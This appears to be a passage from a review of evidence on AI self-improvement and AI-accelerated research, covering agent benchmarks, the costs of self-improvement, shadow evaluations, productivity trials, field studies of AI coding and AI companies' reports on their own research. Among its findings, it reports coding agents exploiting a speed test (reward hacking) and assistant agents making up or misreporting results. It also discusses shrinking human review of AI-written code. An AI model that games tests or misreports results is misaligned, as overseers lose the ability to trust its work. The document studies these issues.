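The gains carried over to other tasks. The final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. One benchmark involved a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem that AIDE² had never worked on.

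Much of the improvement came from practical engineering. The original agent put its entire history into most prompts, while the final one used short summaries, which made its prompts seven to about 50 times shorter. The final agent also switched strategy regularly instead of always refining its best solution. One of the new rules never affected which solution the agent chose.

The agents also cheated less as AIDE² rewrote them. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small pieces of chip code, then checked whether the code was still faster when it ran inside a real training program. The share of cases where the agent exploited the test fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the commercial agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent exploited the test in about 12 and the commercial agent in about 15, a difference too small to show that the final agent cheats less than the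 commercial one.

In the main run, however, Weco's commercial agent proposed all 99 rewrites, using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run shows that one AI system can repeatedly improve another, but not that the improved system is better at making further improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in an "ignition test". They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop for 50 steps. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the commercial agent in charge, repeating each version three times. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the commercial agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to call either one better.

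The test also left out the original agent. If it had done much worse than the improved agent in the outer loop, that would have shown that the rewrites made the agent better at improving agents, even though the improved agent only matched the commercial one. Srikanth and colleagues say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

The main run and both sets of follow-up runs all ended with a grade of about 0.78. This could mean that little room for improvement remained on these tasks, as Ord would expect of a loop that never changes the underlying model.

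### What it costs to check an improvement

In AIDE², testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing it. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this cost for several published methods. They used two models to run agents through a series of programming and command-line tasks. Between tasks, the agents could update their notes, skills or harness. The simplest method kept a short note, revised it after failures and never tested whether the note helped.

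The table gives the average share of tasks solved and the total tokens used across both models and both kinds of task. The last column shows how many of the tokens used for self-improvement went to checking.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens (billions) | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 54% | 0.93 | none |
| Short note | 59% | 0.95 | none |
| Meta-Harness | 57% | 2.55 | 75% |
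| EvoSkill | 55% | 3.04 | 78% |
| RRSI | 55% | 2.73 | 94% |

The percentages in the last column leave out the tokens that the agents spent on the tasks themselves. With those included, checking used about 48–61% of all tokens in the three methods with high token use. These methods check an update by rerunning earlier tasks, often for several versions at once. In one setting, EvoSkill spent 497 million tokens retesting versions it already had, compared with 182 million on the 89 tasks it was supposed to solve.

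The expensive methods therefore tripled the cost without doing better than a short note. The differences in success are small, though. On one set of 105 tasks, the note-keeping agent solved 51 and Meta-Harness 48. The series were also short, which left few tasks over which to recover the cost of an expensive improvement. A company that used the improved agent for millions of tasks could do so much more easily.

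*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests an even more uneven split. In its test with a hundred cases, evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while the reasoning that produced the change took about 0.03% of the compute.

Checking may also require more test runs as agents improve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers an agent whose reward falls short of the maximum by a fraction u. In the worst case, the number of runs needed to confirm a further gain grows at least in proportion to 1/u. An agent at 99% of the maximum would then need about ten times as many runs as one at 90%. When two versions succeed at nearly every task, most runs give no information about which is better.

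Harder tasks would show the difference between versions again, but someone has to write them and find a way to score them. In the growth models, this extra work would have the same effect as ideas getting harder to find, because each further gain would take more compute.

### Designing training algorithms

A better training algorithm can help every model a company trains afterwards, while a better harness helps only the agents that use it. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that if the feedback loop is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from training algorithms. They tested six AI systems on ten research projects, each with a different kind of algorithm.

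The system had four hours on one advanced chip to change the project's code, with a quick approximate score as a guide. Chi and colleagues then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the resulting model with a test the system couldn't access. They scored all the results on a single scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm's result and 1.0 is the best possible result on that measure.

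The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250, which is about 17% of the way from the original algorithm's score to the maximum. In 124 of 290 attempts, the final result was worse than the starting point.

The scale makes the results look worse than they are. For some projects, a score of 1.0 would require a model to solve every test problem or to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no algorithm could do. A little over half of the attempts matched or beat code that researchers had written and used, which is a more informative result.

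Most attempts didn't change the algorithm. Of the 263 that changed anything, 141 only adjusted how the training ran, such as its settings or length. The other 122 changed what or how the model learned, and they scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Changing the algorithm may not explain the whole gap, because systems that reasoned for longer were more likely to try it and may also have done better work generally. The share of attempts that changed the algorithm rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

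Older software already adjusts settings well. Chi and colleagues cite a study of autoresearch, Karpathy's system in which an agent repeatedly edits a small training program. In that study, the agent's edits behaved like a search for better settings, and standard search algorithms outperformed the agent. This fits Lambert's experience with AutoML.

AI4AI-Bench covers only one step of the feedback loop. Its projects train small models for tasks such as generating images or molecules, and nobody used the improved algorithms to train a better research agent.

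### Choosing the method

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents designed their own research on whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem with AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other.

Anthropic measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000.

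People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, although Anthropic describes the project as open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues class it with the tasks that a computer can check. The agents worked for about ten times the hours two people work in an ordinary week, and their method did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. The experiment shows that agents can work out for themselves how to get a high score, but it was much less certain that the score led to something useful.

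### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call "shadow evaluation" to test agents on questions that have no score. They worked with the teams that wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent received the main question of each paper and had to write its own paper about it without seeing the original. Researchers from those teams then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

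The method has advantages over sending AI-written papers to a conference, where developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that get in. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Researchers who have written a paper on the same question know the subject far better than most reviewers, and the agent can't look up their findings.

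One question concerned the character traits, or "personas", of language models and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resemble its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips and full access to the web. They could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

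The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from one to six, the paper on personas got a two and the paper on tables got a one. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators had estimated the chance that such a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faults on rented machines and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

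The agents failed mainly because they gave up good ideas too soon and kept bad ones too long. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. The agent working on tables tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no good method existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

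The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than starting again. They also lost track of their instructions and resources. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Assistant agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time. Such checks can prevent false results, but they didn't help the agents choose better experiments.

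After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' harness. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to solve the main problems. AIDE² succeeded at a similar task, but it had a score for every rewrite. To test one rewrite properly on open-ended research, an agent would have to work for days and an expert would have to judge the result.

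### How far the failures generalise

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. An agent with a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row about half the time. Ruling out a 30% success rate with 95% confidence would take nine failures in a row. The agents' logs are more convincing evidence, because they record the same mistakes on two unrelated questions.

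The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have published the reviews and many of the agents' records so that others can check their judgement. A strict reviewer might give a weak rejection to a paper that deserved a weak acceptance, but probably wouldn't give it a one or a two out of six.

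Limited resources don't explain the result well either. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power, but they had helped set the agents' budget at a level they thought was enough for the question, and the agents stopped before spending it all.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a suitable real-world dataset, which the first agent had used only in its last experiments. But like the first agent, Sol ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. A better model might have done better, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

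Some measures of judgement are improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures don't mean that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. But the rise suggests that newer models might abandon a bad approach sooner than the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

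Agents that fail at open-ended research, such as writing a good conference paper, could still speed up much of AI development if, as Anthropic and Clark argue, AI advances mainly through routine scaling and fixing. Kirgis and colleagues accept this possibility and say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

Most other tests have the opposite bias. They use clearly scored tasks, which are also the easiest for companies to train models on, so a fast rise in scores probably overstates how quickly AI is improving at research as a whole.

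AI reviewers could narrow this difference by scoring open-ended work. In the shadow evaluations, they rejected the agents' drafts for many of the right reasons, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could be used to train better research agents. But they had no good paper to test the reviewers on, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same results.

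## Trials and field studies of people working with AI

People in companies still choose most of the tasks, check the results and decide what to use. Tests of agents working alone leave out this human work. A randomised trial can include it by giving people AI for some tasks and not others, and a field study can track what a company produces as its staff start using AI. The best studies of both kinds are about ordinary software.

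### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on large open-source projects (whose code anyone can read) with strict quality standards, and had contributed to them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

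The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. The recorded time also included making the changes that reviewers asked for.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

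The estimated slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) was much more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Programmers can sincerely report a speedup when they have slowed down, so a survey can get even the direction of the effect wrong. But the study covered only 16 people using early tools, so we can't use the size of their error to decide how much to discount a later survey.

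The trial was also a hard setting for AI. People who know a project well can do its tasks quickly, and strict standards make checking slower. Under the delegation formula, AI therefore had to succeed more often to save time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

### Why the follow-up was hard to read

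METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new programmers, the cut was 4%, with a margin of error from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

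METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the experiment missed people and tasks that benefited most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

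Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine four-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4%, and one 20-hour task that it shortens to two hours. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks by 35%. If the programmer withholds the long task from the experiment, the measured cut is 4%.

An informal reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), suggests that programmers have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up most. It estimates a 12% speedup on tasks where they had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Even 12% is modest, though AI may have helped more with the tasks that programmers withheld from the experiment than with any they submitted.

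Time was also harder to measure than in the first trial. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others chose different tasks because they had AI. If someone uses AI to build a tool in two hours that would have taken 20 by hand, it has saved 18 hours of useful work only if they would have built the tool without AI. In its May 2026 survey, METR therefore asked separately about the increase in speed and the increase in the value of what people produced.

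### A company that doubled its output of code

Researchers running field studies don't have to persuade people to give up AI, but they can't assign it at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

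The study covers 802 programmers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the average active programmer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company had also raised its spending on Claude Code from $42 to $856 per programmer per month in nine months, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects since adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

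The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose faster than pull requests as a whole. Programmers may have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones made by AI, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

AI use raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, though the true effect there could have been zero. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, whose programmers worked on mature projects.

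### Where the work piled up

Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company handled the difference mainly with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

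Much of the remaining human review became approval without comment. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Careful human review therefore behaved much like the fixed slow step in Amdahl's law. If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had commented on no more than they did, output could have risen only about 1.7-fold.

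Pull requests that did get careful review also waited longer. The slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first code to merge before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same programmer in the same month and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

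*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. This may be because people gave agents narrower tasks or because agents' work received less scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some without recording it.

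*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the closest evidence to AI companies' own code. It covers public projects at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code had traceable AI use. This suggests that they were paying less attention, but more verbose code would also lower the figure.

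At the company that He and colleagues studied, less human review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. Programmers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a merge is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers are more lenient, and none of these measures would reflect faults that nobody had noticed yet.

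### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work past the merged pull request and toward a finished product, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with one who was similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

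The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which edit code while the person watches; and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone. The table shows how much each added to output after 21 to 30 weeks, as a percentage of the earlier level. A "commit" is a saved set of changes, and a "release" is a packaged version of the software.

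| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All tools, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 1.3 |

The headline comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases slightly exaggerates the difference, because the release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

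People may start using a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would inflate the tool's measured effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using Docker, a programming tool without AI. Its users made 23% more commits in the long run, so a busy period could explain part of the increase with AI agents, but probably not most of it.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at software released to the public. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in Apple's store, Google's app store or the Chrome extension store. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

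Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. If the number of new apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, as reported, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Their main result, that total use hasn't grown, doesn't depend on this calculation.

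### Does a slow step explain the difference?

We can use Amdahl's law to estimate what share of the work behind a release AI would have to speed up to produce these results. For autocomplete, 36% more commits and 10% more releases imply a share of about 35%. If that share stays the same, autocomplete and interactive agents together should raise releases by about 26%. The estimated increase is 30%, so the averages fit well with the assumption that AI leaves a fixed share of the work no faster.

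The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the effect of autocomplete on releases could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Results for single products are also inconsistent. Among users of OpenAI's Codex, commits written by people rose by 94%, which should have raised releases by about 20%. Releases didn't rise, and the upper end of the margin of error is only about 9%. Users of Claude Code released 29% more. The two groups may do different kinds of work, but in that case the same share can't be used for both.

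Demirer and colleagues use a richer model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Fitted to the autocomplete data, it gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. With these settings, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if human effort at every later stage stayed the same. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must have helped with later stages too, and the slowest stage changes as tools take on more of the process.

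Other explanations fit the same numbers. A project that publishes a new version every month will show no increase in releases even if each version contains twice as much. People may use AI to write small programs for themselves that they never meant to publish. Some releases may come after the study's 30 weeks. Downloads could be limited by users' attention, since people don't have more time for apps when more apps are available.

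The three studies also measure output at different points. METR timed whole tasks, including changes after review, and found effects ranging from a slowdown to a modest gain. He et al. counted pull requests, which come before a release, and found a large gain after the company had removed human review from many of them, but they have no data on releases. On GitHub, all the tools together multiplied pull requests by 2.5 but releases by only about 1.3, so a doubling of pull requests at the company might have led to a much smaller increase in finished software.

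### What carries over to AI research

These studies can be used to check Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 9% more productive, short of the 15% that the growth condition requires. If He and colleagues' 1.46-fold gain replaces the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, each point raises productivity by about 2.4%, or by 4.7% using the raw 2.09-fold increase. Either figure would leave the loop far below the threshold, at least if AI companies benefited no more than the company He and colleagues studied.

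AI companies may well benefit more, because their engineers get new models first and know them well. An internal tool also doesn't have to win customers, so the flat app downloads are weak evidence about whether faster coding helps research. But AI companies' engineers are probably more like the most active programmers, who gained less from interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues found that these agents raised commits by 62% for the most active quarter of programmers and by 217% for the least active quarter.

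The tools have also changed quickly. Among people who started using Claude Code soon after its release, the gain in commits levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the better model. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose as people gained experience with AI, but it couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of model improvements over the same period. If better models caused most of the gain, an average over the past year understates what the next model will add. If experience caused most of it, some of the gain would have come without better models, and the feedback loop is weaker than the rise in output suggests.

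AI research also has slow steps that ordinary software development lacks. The company in He and colleagues' study could let an AI reviewer approve a change, but an AI research team would still have to wait for training runs. A research team could also double its pull requests by testing twice as many poor ideas, without improving its next model.

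## What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have data about their own research that nobody else can collect, including their engineers' code, their agents' logs and their spending on experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of it in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most of the published figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, which is much easier to record than progress. Others are ratings by the companies' own staff or models.

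### Who writes the code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts the merged lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the other lines include code that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

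The share of code written by AI can't show a speedup on its own, because a company's AI could write all of its code without the company producing any more than before. The share also depends heavily on how the company traces which code its AI wrote. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as many lines a day that quarter as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of them, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have written more by hand than they did then, so much of that 20% is probably generated code or Claude's work that the tracing missed.

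Even when AI writes a high share of the code, the work can also involve a lot of human effort. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests involve little human interaction. If pull requests are all about the same size, at least 63% of Google's code is written by AI with more than a little human interaction.

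Anthropic has found that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers merged more code, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though some disagree.

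### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in merged code overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out how large a gain it implies. Suppose researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and AI multiplies their code output by M but helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model,

uplift = M^β

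The people Kwa asked typically thought coding took up about half of a researcher's time. An eightfold increase in code would then give an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work is one. Kwa also calculated the uplift for other values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
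|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free many hours for other work. If σ is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour would produce the same increase in code. The uplift is similar in both cases.

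Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence. When σ is close to one, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to

−ln M + (ln M)² / 2

This expression is zero when ln M is 2, so M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight. If code output rose twentyfold, the uplift would be 4.5 with σ at 1 but only 3.4 with σ at 0.5.

The result depends much more on β. The simple formula gives an uplift of exactly two if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa considers β very uncertain and sets it to one half only for simplicity.

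The code itself may also have changed. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the trial measured this in only ten people, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 2.6. Applying the same correction to Anthropic lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

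Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters. Kwa is less sure how much of the new code is useful. His colleagues at METR now build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. Some people may also write more code because writing it with AI is fun.

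His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics when he published the estimate.

An uplift of 2.5 for researchers speeds up research by less than 2.5 times, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast. That is about 3% per point over the 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index that Cunningham and colleagues used, compared with the 15% per point that self-sustaining acceleration requires. However, much of the rise in code output was recent. It went from 2.5 to 8 times in about half a year, which at 15 index points a year implies a gain of a little over 4% per point.

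### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

The poll asked only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. That excludes work like a project in April, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic lists it among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. The fixes therefore reduced errors without saving the company four years of an engineer's time.

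It is unclear what respondents meant by four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, in which Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost their AI tools but could do four hours of work in each hour. The post's title continues "I would radically shorten my timelines", meaning its author would then expect very powerful AI much sooner.

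That reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift would make research about 2.1 times as fast. But in the Mythos Preview system card, published in April, Anthropic wrote that the effect of AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Either the staff overestimated their uplift, or labour matters less for progress than the formula assumes.

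Earlier figures from Anthropic show a similar gap. When the company surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.6, the median answer was that it doubled productivity, and individual answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 times. Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%.

METR asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, rather than the amount. They estimated that AI had raised it 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier research on overestimates. When METR looked at some respondents' public work, the highest estimates seemed exaggerated.

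### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Claude was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

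METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any important field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It then wrote a second version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover the changes Anthropic planned to make, and still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

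METR recommended a larger survey with better wording and finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might reveal a change sooner. The March poll of 130 people was probably large enough, and a bigger sample can't correct an error that most respondents share.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low". But it was less confident in this rating than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests could no longer show whether a new model was still safely below a dangerous level.

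In its November review of the August report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already passed an early-warning threshold for automated research. By then, METR had also estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

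Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic's own models rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records. A model reading these might see the request and the finished work but miss corrections made in conversation, and so rate Claude's part too highly.

Anthropic says other companies could reproduce the index (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure would be more trustworthy if different companies' models gave similar ratings, but those models would need access to the same internal records.

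Even an accurate rating wouldn't measure speed. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads used to take up 26% of staff time and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, this makes the whole process at most 1.35 times as fast. The index doesn't measure supervision, which reduces the gain, or Claude's help with the rest of the work, which adds to it.

A change in the mix of work can also raise the index. If Claude leads one task in 100, and the company then adds 34 new tasks that Claude can lead, its share rises from 1% to 26% even though people do as much of the original work as before. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping the mix of tasks fixed when it compares months.

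The steep rise since February isn't strong evidence of acceleration either. Claude may have improved steadily but become good enough to lead many similar tasks within the same few months. The index would then jump, and level off once Claude was leading those tasks.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time in August. This figure measures the AI labour going into research. How much that labour speeds up progress depends on how much of the agents' work is useful.

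### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had reached the goal. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results.

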